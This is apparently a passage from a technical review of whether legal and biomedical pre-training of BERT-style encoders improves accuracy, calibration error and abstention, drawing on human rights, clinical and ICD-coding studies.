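A model's size can matter more than legal pre-training. In Stammbach's results, the large general ModernBERT beat the base-sized legal one on Supreme Court subjects (68.6 against 67.5), CaseHOLD (76.9 against 76.1) and citation search (73.9 against 71.5). In *LEXTREME*, Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues ran five general multilingual encoders on 11 legal datasets in 24 languages, and scores rose with the number of parameters. But larger models do not always do better. Chalkidis and colleagues built a small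 Legal-BERT with about a third of BERT's parameters, and it did about as well as the full-sized version on most of their datasets. Differences in size are far greater among recent language models. *LAMUS* (2026), a study of arguments in US case law, compares Legal-BERT, which has 110 million parameters, with models such as SaulLM, a legal model with 54 billion. A difference between those two models' scores could come from size or architecture as easily as from the training text.

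Architecture determines how much of a document the encoder can read. When Stammbach cut Supreme Court opinions off at 512 tokens, the base-sized general ModernBERT scored 56.8, and with 8,192 tokens it scored 65.3. This 8.5-point gain was larger than any gain from legal pre-training in the same experiments. Legal pre-training also helped more with shorter inputs. It added 4.7 points at 512 tokens and 2.2 at 8,192 for the base model, and 4.0 and 0.7 for the large one. Familiarity with legal wording may help more when the encoder has only the opening of an opinion to work from. In the Russian experiments, legal pre-training similarly lowered the loss on hidden words by 0.109 at 512 tokens and by 0.066 at 8,192, though Litvak and colleagues caution that the longer inputs also contain different words to predict.

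The small network on top of the encoder can affect accuracy about as much as legal pre-training does. When Paul and Goyal replaced the one used in LexGLUE and changed some training settings, CaseLawBERT's score on the human rights task rose from 70.3 to 72.9, which is slightly more than Legal-BERT gained over BERT on the same task.

The effect of vocabulary is harder to isolate. In the CaseHOLD study, the encoder with a legal vocabulary scored 1.5 points higher than the one with BERT's vocabulary, and both trained for two million steps. But the first trained only on court decisions, while the second trained on books and Wikipedia for half its steps, so the extra legal text may explain the difference. A legal vocabulary also reduces the number of tokens only slightly. Stammbach found that ModernBERT's general vocabulary splits Supreme Court opinions into 1.9% more tokens than a legal one does,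 and RoBERTa's into 3.7% more.

The effect of the training text alone is clearest where researchers kept the architecture, size, vocabulary and number of training steps the same. Only the CaseHOLD study did this. It compared BERT (double) with the further-trained CaseLawBERT and found that legal pre-training changed scores by −2.3 to 5.7 points, depending on the task. ModernBERT gained 0.7 to 2.2 points in a similar comparison, but there was no control trained for the same number of extra steps on general text.

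Pre-training on a broad mixture of legal text is not always the best choice. In *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models*, Siddig and Georges (2026) gave nine encoders extra training on the structure and content of German traffic law, then tested whether they could judge answers to questions about it as correct or incorrect. Before the extra training, plain BERT and Legal-BERT both scored a macro-F1 below 50, the score expected from random guessing. Afterwards, plain BERT reached 63.0 and Legal-BERT only 56.9, while an encoder specialised in human rights cases reached 86.4. Siddig and Georges suggest that the different kinds of law in Legal-BERT's corpus interfere with one another. The evidence for this is thin, because language models wrote the questions and the test covers only ten paragraphs of one regulation.

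Stammbach's results on LegalLAMA, a test that asks a model to fill in missing legal terms, show more directly how an encoder changes with the text it is trained on. After further pre-training on US court opinions, the large ModernBERT's first guess was right for 62% of American legal terms, up from 53%, but for 47% of terms from the European Court of Human Rights, down from 52%.

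## Calibration error in domain-adapted and general encoders

Legal pre-training can raise accuracy by a few points, but its effect on calibration depends on whether confidence rises by the same amount. Few researchers have compared specialist and general encoders on expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Their results are easier to interpret alongside earlier figures for general encoders alone.

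### General encoders in 2020

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) measured the ECE of BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks. In inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In paraphrase detection, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. In continuation, it picks the most plausible of four endings for a sentence.

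They fine-tuned each model on one dataset per task, then tested it on unseen examples from that dataset and on text of a different kind. For instance, a model trained to compare questions from the website Quora was also tested on comparing tweets. For the continuation task, the second test was HellaSWAG, a dataset built to exploit the statistical biases of pre-trained models. For comparison, they included ESIM, a small network whose only pre-trained part is its word vectors. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over five fine-tuning runs. "Scaled" means after temperature scaling.

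| Test set | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT, scaled | RoBERTa, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, same dataset | 1.33 | 2.54 | 1.93 | 1.14 | 0.84 |
| Inference, other genres | 12.78 | 7.03 | 3.62 | 3.61 | 1.46 |
| Paraphrase, Quora questions | 3.65 | 2.71 | 2.33 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Paraphrase, tweets | 8.38 | 8.51 | 9.55 | 7.15 | 7.86 |
| Continuation, same dataset | 7.01 | 2.49 | 1.76 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
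| Continuation, HellaSWAG | 19.57 | 12.62 | 11.93 | 12.83 | 11.22 |

Both encoders had an ECE below 3% on familiar text, although they have about 27 times as many parameters as ESIM. ECE rose for every model on unfamiliar text. BERT's accuracy at choosing continuations fell from 79% on familiar text to 34% on HellaSWAG, where random guessing would give 25%. Its average confidence also fell, to at most 47%, but remained higher than its accuracy.

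Desai and Durrett chose each temperature on examples similar to the training data. Temperature scaling nearly removed calibration error on such text but did little for tweets or HellaSWAG. For BERT, the best temperature was 0.99 on SWAG, the original continuation dataset, and 3.61 on HellaSWAG. A developer would need labelled examples from the new dataset to find the second value.

They also tried label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability of 0.9 for the correct answer instead of 1. This cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.9% to 2.1% but raised it from 1.8% to 8.8% on the familiar test set, so smoothing is worth using only if the developer expects unfamiliar text.

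RoBERTa had a lower ECE than BERT on five of the six test sets before scaling. The two models are the same size, but RoBERTa was pre-trained on more text, all of it general, and for more steps. Extra training steps can therefore distort comparisons of ECE as well as accuracy.

The 2020 figures may also understate calibration error. Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned transformers with logistic regression, a classical method with good calibration, and found the transformers markedly overconfident. They add that ECE hides this overconfidence when accuracy is high, because correct predictions dominate the average.

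### Human rights cases with split votes

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, directly compare the ECE of a legal and a general encoder in a study of disagreement among judges. At the European Court of Human Rights, judges vote on each article separately, in a chamber of seven or a Grand Chamber of 17, and the judgment records the count. The researchers extracted these votes for the LexGLUE cases. About 7% of the 17,604 pairs of a case and an alleged article had a split vote, and in about 60% of the split chamber votes only one judge dissented.

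In this variant of the task, the input includes the invoked articles. The table gives results on the 1,575 test pairs as the average and standard deviation over three training runs. The last row shows how far the model's probability was from the share of judges who voted for a violation. All figures are percentages or points out of 100, and lower is better except for macro-F1.

| Measure | BERT | Legal-BERT |
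|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 65.53 ± 6.22 | 68.75 ± 1.13 |
| ECE, all pairs | 21.10 ± 4.14 | 23.75 ± 1.08 |
| ECE, 1,463 unanimous pairs | 20.68 ± 4.08 | 23.32 ± 1.01 |
| ECE, 112 split pairs | 27.61 ± 5.11 | 29.92 ± 2.81 |
| ECE, all pairs, after temperature scaling | 3.21 ± 1.40 | 2.99 ± 0.83 |
| Distance from the judges' votes, all pairs | 29.15 ± 2.20 | 26.23 ± 1.00 |

Legal-BERT was about three points more accurate than BERT, but its expected calibration error was 2.65 points higher. Neither difference is reliable, because there were only three runs and BERT's results varied by four points or more between them. Legal-BERT's results varied much less between runs, which may be a practical advantage for a developer who can train only once.

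After temperature scaling, the two encoders were equally well calibrated. The best temperatures were between 5.5 and 5.8, compared with only 1.0 to 1.4 on familiar text in the 2020 study. Temperatures this high are enough to lower a confidence of 0.99 to about 0.70. Before scaling, both encoders were badly overconfident on these cases, and legal pre-training did not prevent it.

ECE compares each answer with the Court's decision, which reflects only the majority. Joris Baan and colleagues argued in 2022 that this makes it unsuitable wherever people disagree, and Xu and colleagues apply the argument to judges. Suppose a chamber finds a violation by four votes to three, and a model matches that split by giving a violation a probability of 4/7, or 0.57. Over many such cases, its answers would all count as correct at a confidence of 0.57, for an ECE of 0.43. A model that gave 0.99 would have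 a far lower ECE, even though the judges were nearly evenly divided.

Disagreement among judges has little effect on overall ECE because few votes are split. If a model reproduced the votes perfectly, its ECE over all test pairs would be about 1% if every split were six to one, and about 3% if every split were four to three. Disagreement therefore cannot explain an ECE above 20%. It could explain much of the 3% that remains after scaling, so a difference of one percentage point or less is not a sound basis for choosing between two scaled models.

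Legal-BERT does better on distance from the judges' votes. Because 93% of the votes are unanimous, a model scores well on this measure mainly by giving the right answer a high probability, so more accurate models have an advantage. Temperature scaling raised Legal-BERT's distance from 26.2 to 36.6 because it moved probabilities away from 0 and 1, which had been right for most unanimous cases. On split votes the distance fell from 41.0 to 28.3, but Xu and colleagues attribute this to the same shift in probabilities rather than to the model better identifying which cases divide judges.

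Fine-tuning on the vote shares instead of the final outcomes closed the gap between the encoders even without scaling, with an ECE of 22.3 for Legal-BERT and 22.6 for BERT.

### Six biomedical datasets

In a broader study, Sinha and colleagues compared BERT with BioBERT, its biomedical counterpart, on three English datasets, and CamemBERT with CamemBERT-bio on three French ones. They tested each encoder in a plain version and in versions that estimate uncertainty by making the final layer slightly random. DropConnect sets some of the layer's weights to zero at random, Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off some of its inputs, and variational inference draws each weight from a learned bell curve. They ran the layer three times and averaged the results, which spreads probability over several classes when the runs disagree.

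The table gives results for the plain versions, averaged over ten training runs. Each cell gives the general encoder's result first, then the biomedical encoder's.

| Dataset | Training examples | Macro-F1 | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedABS: condition described in an abstract | 8,662 | 60.4 → 60.8 | 61.0 → 61.3 | 0.139 → 0.145 |
| MedNLI: inference between clinical sentences | 11,232 | 73.9 → 77.2 | 73.8 → 77.2 | 0.128 → 0.158 |
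| SMOKING: smoking status in hospital records | 398 | 27.1 → 25.0 | 45.8 → 51.6 | 0.296 → 0.226 |
| PxSLU: intent of a spoken prescription (French) | 1,386 | 32.3 → 33.1 | 88.2 → 80.2 | 0.456 → 0.393 |
| MedMCQA: number of right answers to an exam question (French) | 2,171 | 28.6 → 28.2 | 63.9 → 61.1 | 0.326 → 0.303 |
| MORFITT: specialty of an abstract (French) | 1,514 | 49.8 → 53.5 | 59.0 → 61.8 | 0.232 → 0.210 |

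MedNLI is the clearest case of accuracy improving while calibration worsened. BioBERT's F1 was 3.3 points higher than BERT's, but its ECE was also 0.03 higher. On MedABS, its ECE was 0.006 higher, well within the variation between runs. On the other four datasets, BioBERT had the lower ECE. Those four are much smaller than the other two, but with six datasets that may be a coincidence.

The uncertainty methods could improve F1 and calibration at once. On MedNLI, BioBERT with variational inference reached an F1 of 77.1 and an ECE of 0.104, better than plain BERT on both. But on the hospital records, the same method raised BioBERT's ECE from 0.226 to 0.320. Across four versions on each of six datasets, the biomedical encoder had a lower ECE than an otherwise identical general encoder in 14 of 24 comparisons, not much more than chance would give.

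Sinha and colleagues ranked all the classifiers by ECE on each dataset and found no significant difference between biomedical and general encoders. A separate analysis, which estimated how much each factor contributed to a score, suggested that biomedical pre-training slightly worsened ECE. The researchers suspect that variation between runs explains the disagreement. In the second analysis, the dataset mattered considerably more than the encoder or the uncertainty method. For example, all eight classifiers had an ECE between 0.12 and 0.15 on MedABS, but between 0.14 and 0.51 on the French prescriptions. The researchers did not apply temperature scaling, so some of these differences might be easy to correct.

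### Does domain pre-training concentrate probability?

The reason to expect a conflict between specialisation and calibration is an argument about entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

where the sum runs over the classes. With three classes, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, and probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.04. If domain pre-training concentrates probability on one answer, as Sinha and colleagues expect, it should lower entropy.

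One possible mechanism is that an encoder familiar with a field's vocabulary learns to classify its training examples sooner, leaving more of fine-tuning to inflate its confidence. Guo and colleagues described this inflation.

Even if this happens, ECE need not rise. If confidence and accuracy rise by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same. If the model was underconfident, more confidence improves its calibration. By this argument, calibration worsens only when confidence grows faster than accuracy in a model that was not underconfident.

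A medical example shows that a model can be well calibrated even when most of its scores are close to 0 or 1. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), specialist BERT models with six or more layers had an ECE of about 0.03 at detecting reports with errors, although at least 80% of their scores were close to 0 or 1. A four-layer version had only 39% of its scores in that range and an ECE of 0.165.

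On the French prescriptions, CamemBERT was mostly underconfident. It was right 88% of the time, and because confidence cannot exceed 1, overconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of its ECE of 0.456. At least 0.33 must therefore be underconfidence. The biomedical encoder had a lower ECE, which is consistent with the concentration argument. But its accuracy was also eight points lower, and a drop in accuracy alone brings an underconfident model's accuracy closer to its confidence. The biomedical encoder's accuracy varied by 24 points between runs, which suggests that some runs failed.

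Across the six datasets, ECE changed by roughly as much as accuracy did. Accuracy rose by 0.028 on MORFITT and fell by 0.028 on MedMCQA, while ECE fell by 0.023 on both. Biomedical pre-training would produce such changes if it altered accuracy but barely changed confidence, since higher accuracy lowers ECE for an overconfident model and raises it for an underconfident one. This explanation is a guess, because ECE measures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not its direction.

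Entropy gives some independent evidence. In the plain models, replacing BERT with BioBERT lowered entropy by 0.020 on MedNLI and changed it by 0.006 or less on each of the other datasets, with a slight rise on the hospital records. The predicted probabilities therefore seem to have become more concentrated on MedNLI, the one dataset where ECE rose clearly, and hardly at all elsewhere. If BERT was overconfident on MedNLI, average confidence must have risen by about six points with BioBERT to produce the higher ECE, while accuracy rose by 3.4 points.

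The entropy figures call for caution. BERT's average entropy on MedNLI was 1.016, close to the maximum of 1.099 for three equally likely classes. An average that high limits average confidence to about 0.53. With 74% accuracy, ECE would then be at least 0.2, but the published value is 0.128, so the published entropy and ECE cannot come from the same probabilities. Applying softmax twice before computing entropy would flatten the probabilities in this way and make differences between encoders look smaller than they are.

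On MedNLI, higher ECE did not make BioBERT worse at ranking its answers. Sinha and colleagues calculated how often a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one, which amounts to one minus refinement with entropy as the confidence score. The share was 73.2% for both plain encoders, so BioBERT's additional miscalibration would not affect an abstention rule. With the biomedical encoder, the share rose from 65.4% to 87.2% on the French prescriptions and fell from 75.8% to 71.6% on the hospital records.

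### Other medical comparisons

An older and much smaller test, *Calibrating a Transformer-Based Model's Confidence on Community-Engaged Research Studies*, also suggests that the model whose confidence better separates right from wrong answers can be the worse calibrated one. BERT classified 64% of the studies correctly into three classes, and a biomedical and clinical BERT classified 53% correctly. BERT's average confidence was nearly the same on its right answers (65%) as on its wrong ones (62%), while the biomedical model's differed more (67% and 53%). Yet BERT's overall confidence almost equalled its accuracy, and the biomedical model was overconfident by about 7.5 points. The percentages imply a test set of only 45 studies, so a handful of different answers could reverse the result.

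*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) used encoders to help calculate the uncertainty of other models' answers to questions about medical images. For most of these models, a biomedical encoder separated right answers from wrong ones better than a general encoder did, but the ECE results depended on the model and the method.

Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, compared general and biomedical encoders on a much larger task, assigning diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital notes. The dataset has 8,930 codes, with about 16 per note on average. As with the rare Convention articles, easy "no" answers would make a standard ECE misleadingly low. The researchers therefore calculate the error for each code separately, sort "yes" and "no" predictions into separate bins, and give all bins equal weight.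 The table gives results on the development notes. Frequent codes are the 144 that occur in at least 1,000 training notes.

| Classifier | Macro-F1 | ECE, all codes (%) | ECE, frequent codes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.0 | 3.2 | 18.9 |
| ModernBERT | 10.5 | 2.6 | 18.8 |
| BiomedBERT | 12.8 | 3.2 | 17.1 |
| BiomedBERT, focal loss | 12.9 | 3.1 | 12.1 |
| PLM-ICD, built on BiomedBERT | 20.7 | 4.6 | 10.3 |

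Over all codes, BERT and BiomedBERT had the same ECE, and the general ModernBERT had the lowest. But almost 8,000 codes each occur in fewer than 100 training notes. The classifiers rarely or never predict these codes, so the error on them is close to zero and lowers the average. On frequent codes, the ones a hospital would see predicted, BiomedBERT's ECE was 1.8 points lower than BERT's. BiomedBERT also had the highest macro-F1 of the three basic encoders on these codes, even though it can process only the start of a long note and ModernBERT can process far more.

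Other choices had larger effects than the pre-training text. Focal loss, which gives less weight to training examples the model already classifies correctly with high confidence, cut BiomedBERT's error on frequent codes by five points. PLM-ICD, which splits a note into chunks and learns which parts matter for each code, cut it by almost seven. Giving more weight to "yes" labels during training raised macro-F1 but also overall ECE, from 3.2% to 3.8%.

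Henning and colleagues also warn against pooling the predictions for all labels to calculate one ECE, because overconfidence on one label can cancel underconfidence on another within the same bin. Xu and colleagues report a single ECE for all alleged articles. If they pooled the predictions, as this suggests, Legal-BERT could be better calibrated than BERT on some articles and worse on others, and the published figures would not show it.

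Methods that adjust uncertainty after training seem to work on specialist encoders too. *UAT-LITE* (2026) introduced a method that changes how the encoder weighs the words of a text at prediction time. It cut ECE by about 32% on average across general, biomedical, clinical and scientific versions of BERT. The reductions for BioBERT and ClinicalBERT on medical questions were among the largest, and those for encoders that were already well calibrated, such as RoBERTa on natural language inference, were smaller. Because the encoders were tested on different tasks, these results don't show that specialist pre-training made BioBERT or ClinicalBERT less well calibrated.

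A low ECE on some tasks also does not guarantee good calibration on others. In *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026), several biomedical sentence encoders had low ECE on tasks included in their training but were poorly calibrated on other tasks.

Recent legal work has looked at how well confidence scores rank predictions rather than at calibration error. In *Fairness Beyond Performance*, T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury (2025) conclude from cases in four jurisdictions that domain pre-training improves reliability, but they measured reliability with AURCC and refinement, not ECE.

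## Abstaining on human rights cases: five encoders compared

The most detailed evidence on legal pre-training and abstention comes from the 2024 comparison by Santosh and colleagues. They fine-tuned five encoders on cases of the European Court of Human Rights and measured how well each encoder's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. They concluded that legal pre-training makes confidence more reliable, but that pre-training on a corpus too close to the target court makes it less reliable. The full scores in their appendix support the first conclusion better than the second.

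### Encoders, tasks and configurations

BERT is the only general encoder among the five. The other four are legal encoders with different corpora.

| Encoder | Pre-training text | Training steps | Human rights cases in the legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Books and Wikipedia | 1 million | None |
| InCaseLawBERT | US court decisions, then Indian cases and statutes | 2.3 million | None |
| Legal-BERT | EU, UK and US legal text, European court cases | 1 million | 4.3% |
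| LexLM-base | RoBERTa's general text, then legal text from six legal systems | 1 million after RoBERTa's own | 0.4% of tokens |
| LexLM-large | The same as LexLM-base | 1 million after RoBERTa's own | 0.4% of tokens |

Paul and Goyal made InCaseLawBERT by training CaseLawBERT for 300,000 more steps on the same Indian text they used for InLegalBERT. LexLM is a version of RoBERTa further pre-trained on LeXFiles, a collection of laws, judgments and contracts from the US, the UK, the EU, Canada, India and the Council of Europe. LexLM-large has about 355 million parameters, while the other four encoders have between 110 and 124 million.

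Santosh and colleagues ran all three variants of the human rights task: predicting which articles the applicant invoked (the allegation task), which articles the state violated (the violation task), and which it violated when the model is also given the list of invoked articles (the assisted violation task).

The study combined each of the five encoders with four training losses, which gave 20 classifiers per task. It calculated each classifier's confidence in four ways, which makes 80 configurations per task. It trained every classifier five times from different random starting points, for a total of 300 training runs, and reported the averages.

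### Accuracy and abstention rank the encoders differently

The table gives each encoder's average over its 16 combinations of loss and confidence method, calculated from the published scores. Higher is better for macro-F1, and lower is better for refinement, which measures ranking.

| Encoder | F1, allegation | F1, assisted violation | F1, violation | Refinement, allegation | Refinement, assisted violation | Refinement, violation |
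|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62.5 | 55.3 | 54.8 | 0.161 | 0.108 | 0.125 |
| InCaseLawBERT | 61.7 | 55.1 | 53.5 | 0.148 | 0.098 | 0.107 |
| Legal-BERT | 62.7 | 56.7 | 56.3 | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.113 |
| LexLM-base | 61.9 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.108 |
| LexLM-large | 64.6 | 57.6 | 57.0 | 0.143 | 0.103 | 0.109 |

Santosh and colleagues report that InCaseLawBERT had a lower macro-F1 than BERT on every task, while Legal-BERT, LexLM-base and LexLM-large scored higher than BERT, in ascending order. The appendix results match this ranking for both violation tasks. On the allegation task, however, the appendix results put LexLM-base below BERT, because its score fell to 58.2 with one of the four training losses.

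BERT had the worst abstention scores of the five encoders. Among the four of similar size, InCaseLawBERT had the best scores despite being the least accurate encoder, followed by LexLM-base and then Legal-BERT. The legal encoders of that size had less useful confidence scores when a larger share of their pre-training text was about human rights. The researchers suggest that encoders pre-trained on the Court's judgments pick up misleading patterns from them before fine-tuning.

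Some of these gaps are tiny. InCaseLawBERT's refinement was only 0.001 or 0.002 better than LexLM-base's on each task. On the assisted violation task, LexLM-base had the better area under the risk-coverage curve (AURCC), at 12.4 against 12.7. The published AURCC values appear to be sums over the 1,000 test cases rather than averages, so 12.4 corresponds to about 0.012. The standard deviations in the study's charts measure how much scores vary between losses and confidence methods, not between repeated training runs of the same classifier.

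LexLM-large had the best abstention scores on the allegation task. On the two harder violation tasks, its average AURCC was worse than LexLM-base's (13.4 against 12.4, and 14.8 against 14.5). Santosh and colleagues describe the large model as overconfident on these tasks. The scores show that too many of its errors were among its most confident answers, but these measures cannot detect overconfidence because they depend only on how confidence orders the answers.

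### Monte Carlo dropout

The simplest confidence score, which the study calls softmax response, is the probability that the model gives to its answer. The other three scores use Monte Carlo dropout.

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of the network's internal numbers to zero at each step, so that the model does not come to depend on a few of them. Developers normally switch it off for predictions, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. In this study, the program runs each case through the model ten times, zeroing a different random selection each time, and gets ten slightly different probabilities for each article. If they differ a lot, the prediction deserves less trust.

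There are three ways to turn the ten probabilities into one score:

- The sampled maximum probability is the average of the ten, read in the same way as plain confidence.
- The probability variance measures how far the ten spread around their average. A small variance counts as high confidence.
- BALD, short for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement", is usually the entropy of the average probability minus the average entropy of the ten runs. A low value counts as high confidence.

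Suppose that for one case all ten runs give a probability of 0.5, while for another five runs give 0.95 and five give 0.05. Both cases average 0.5, but variance and BALD are both 0 for the first, and about 0.20 and 0.49 for the second. The first case therefore counts as confident under both measures, although the model is only guessing. Cases like the first should be rare, because the sigmoid is steepest at 0.5, so a small disturbance there changes the probability most.

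Santosh and colleagues found that BALD did very slightly better than the other two dropout scores. They attribute this to BALD measuring ambiguity in the case as well as gaps in the model's knowledge. The usual formula subtracts the ambiguity, as the example shows, but the formula printed in their paper adds the two entropies. Their explanation holds only if their code also adds them.

All three dropout scores were much better than plain confidence. Averaged over encoders and losses, the variance score cut refinement from 0.208 to 0.131 on the allegation task, from 0.161 to 0.082 on the assisted violation task and from 0.171 to 0.092 on the violation task. Each improvement is about 0.08, while the best and worst encoders in the earlier table differ by less than 0.02. The confidence method changes only the order of the model's answers, so differences in accuracy do not affect this comparison.

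Earlier studies disagree about dropout. Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*, tested it on three general language tasks and found it consistently worse than plain confidence with ten runs. It needed 20 or more runs to catch up. Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, used 30 runs on six general tasks, trained each model ten times, and found dropout significantly better on several of them. The human rights results agree with theirs, even though the human rights study used only ten runs. The drawback is the extra computation, since ten runs on a case of up to 64 paragraphs require up to 640 passes through the encoder.

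### The best encoder depends on the confidence method

The first table averages plain confidence with three dropout scores, and separating them changes the result. The table below gives refinement, averaged over the four losses, for plain confidence and dropout variance. It omits the other two dropout methods because their published scores include a few likely misprints, such as a BALD value of 0.026 where the other dropout methods give 0.073 and 0.075.

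| Encoder | Plain, allegation | Plain, assisted violation | Plain, violation | Dropout, allegation | Dropout, assisted violation | Dropout, violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.211 | 0.154 | 0.186 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.105 |
| InCaseLawBERT | 0.194 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.087 | 0.100 |
| Legal-BERT | 0.211 | 0.163 | 0.176 | 0.128 | 0.081 | 0.088 |
| LexLM-base | 0.214 | 0.147 | 0.161 | 0.129 | 0.079 | 0.090 |
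| LexLM-large | 0.209 | 0.196 | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.078 |

With plain confidence, InCaseLawBERT was the best encoder on all three tasks, by a wide margin on the violation task. With dropout, it ranked fourth on all three, ahead of only BERT. Plain confidence accounts for only a quarter of the scores in the overall average, but it largely determines the encoders' order because their scores differ more on it.

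The apparent harm from pre-training on human rights text also disappears with dropout. Legal-BERT and LexLM-base were within 0.003 of each other on every task, although human rights cases make up a larger share of Legal-BERT's corpus. Both did better than InCaseLawBERT, whose corpus has none.

LexLM-large changed most between plain confidence and dropout. It had the worst plain confidence scores on both violation tasks but the best dropout scores on all three tasks, along with the highest macro-F1. An organisation that can run the model ten times per case therefore does not have to trade accuracy for reliability. Xin and colleagues saw a similar pattern on general tasks, where the more accurate models also ranked their answers better.

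Legal pre-training is less certain to help a developer who uses the simplest combination, the ordinary training loss and plain confidence. On the assisted violation task, that combination gave BERT a refinement of 0.123, slightly better than InCaseLawBERT (0.125), Legal-BERT (0.126) and LexLM-base (0.134), and far better than LexLM-large (0.162).

### Three other training losses

Santosh and colleagues also tested three fine-tuning methods intended to improve reliability. The table gives refinement with dropout variance, averaged over the five encoders, and macro-F1 on the violation task.

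| Training loss | Refinement, allegation | Refinement, assisted violation | Refinement, violation | Macro-F1, violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.123 | 0.078 | 0.089 | 55.8 |
| With confident-error regulariser | 0.124 | 0.073 | 0.085 | 56.3 |
| With ECE loss | 0.141 | 0.089 | 0.103 | 55.1 |
| Gambler's loss | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.092 | 55.4 |

**The confident-error regulariser** comes from Xin and colleagues. A regulariser is an extra penalty that the training program adds to the ordinary loss. After each small batch of training cases, the program looks for pairs in which the model got one case wrong and the other right. If the wrong answer has the higher confidence, the penalty is the square of the difference:

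penalty = max(0, confidence of wrong answer − confidence of right answer)²

If the wrong answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the right one 0.7, the penalty is 0.04. If the right answer has the higher confidence, there is no penalty. The developer multiplies the total penalty by a weight and adds it to the loss. On general language tasks, adding the penalty cut the area under the risk-coverage curve by about 10% without harming accuracy.

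On the human rights cases, Santosh and colleagues report that the regulariser improved every abstention score on every task, and they recommend it as the best way to fine-tune, but their appendix shows exceptions. With dropout variance, refinement improved by 0.004 or 0.005 on the violation tasks and did not improve on the allegation task. With plain confidence, the score that the regulariser directly acts on, average refinement got worse on all three tasks, from 0.181 to 0.205 on the allegation task and by 0.001 to 0.005 on the others. They also tried four weights for the regulariser and kept the one with the best AURCC, which gave it an advantage over the ordinary loss, which has no such weight to tune.

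Small batches may explain the weak effect. The base-sized encoders trained on eight cases at a time. LexLM-large trained on two, so the regulariser had at most one pair per article to compare. The problem is worst for rare articles. For example, only about 3.5% of batches of eight contain a violation of Article 9. In the study, the regulariser did help more on frequently violated articles.

**The ECE loss** adds the expected calibration error of each batch, calculated with ten bins, to the ordinary loss. It made refinement worse on all three tasks and slightly reduced accuracy. Santosh and colleagues attribute this to the accuracy term in the ECE formula. Training relies on how the loss responds to tiny changes in the model's parameters, but these almost never turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the accuracy term gives no signal.

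Batch size is probably a problem here as well. If a model is right 95% of the time on some article, its ideal confidence is 0.95. But a batch of eight will usually contain eight right answers, and the penalty is then lowest at a confidence of 1. Most batches therefore push the model towards the certainty that the loss is meant to prevent.

**The gambler's loss** lets the model learn to abstain. *Deep Gamblers*, the 2019 paper that introduced it, treats each prediction as a bet. *Deep Gamblers* (2019) adds one extra output to the possible answers, and the model divides its stake between the answers and this reserve. A stake on the right answer comes back in full, a stake on a wrong answer is lost, and a stake in the reserve returns a fixed fraction, 1/r. The loss is

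L = −log [ p(right answer) + p(reserve) / r ]

When the model puts nothing in reserve, this loss equals the ordinary one, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also notes. An uncertain model can limit its loss by putting more in reserve, and a large reserve signals that a person should review the case.

Whether abstaining can reduce the loss depends on r, because the reserve returns 1/r of the stake placed on it. On a yes-or-no question, a model can always recover half its stake by splitting it equally between "yes" and "no", so the reserve is useful only if r is below 2. At r = 1 the reserve returns the whole stake, and the best strategy is never to answer. Only values between 1 and 2 can train a model to answer some yes-or-no questions and abstain on others. With r = 1.5, for instance, putting the whole stake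 on the reserve gives a loss of 0.41. Betting on the answers gives an average loss of 0.67 when one answer has a 60% chance of being right, and 0.20 when it has a 95% chance.

Santosh and colleagues tried r values of 1, 5, 6.5 and 14. They write that they adapted all their techniques by treating each article as a separate yes-or-no question. If that includes the gambler's loss, none of the four values could have taught the model when to abstain, and the experiment may be a poor test of the method. Accuracy stayed close to that of the ordinary loss, but refinement got worse on all three tasks. There are other reasons to expect little from the method, however. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that when large language models learn to abstain in training, most of the apparent gain comes from better answers rather than better decisions about when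 to abstain.

### Could rare violations explain the result?

InCaseLawBERT had the lowest macro-F1 but a good AURCC, and rare articles could produce this combination. For five of the 14 articles in the study, the Court found a violation in fewer than 1% of the training cases. Suppose five of 1,000 test cases involve a violation of one such article. A model that always answers "no" makes five errors and has an F1 of 0. A model that finds three of the five violations but raises six false alarms makes eight errors and has an F1 of 0.43. If both rank their answers equally well, the model that always answers "no" will have the better AURCC because it makes fewer errors.

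The published scores suggest that InCaseLawBERT's good AURCC came partly from making fewer errors of the kind that macro-F1 largely ignores. The study reports refinement and the reversed pair proportion, which have the same numerator, so dividing one by the other gives a rough estimate of the share of decisions each encoder got wrong. On the violation task, with dropout variance, this share is about 6.4% for InCaseLawBERT and 6.9% for BERT, against 7.5% to 7.8% for the three encoders with the highest macro-F1. The estimates are rough because both scores are averages over 14 articles.

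There is some evidence against this explanation. On the allegation task, Paul and Goyal found that InCaseLawBERT and BERT had almost the same recall (69.5% and 69.3%) and precision (77.4% and 77.5%). Recall is the share of true labels that a model predicts, and precision is the share of its predicted labels that are correct. InCaseLawBERT was therefore no less likely than BERT to predict a label. But Paul and Goyal gave rare articles more weight in training, which makes a model less likely to miss them.

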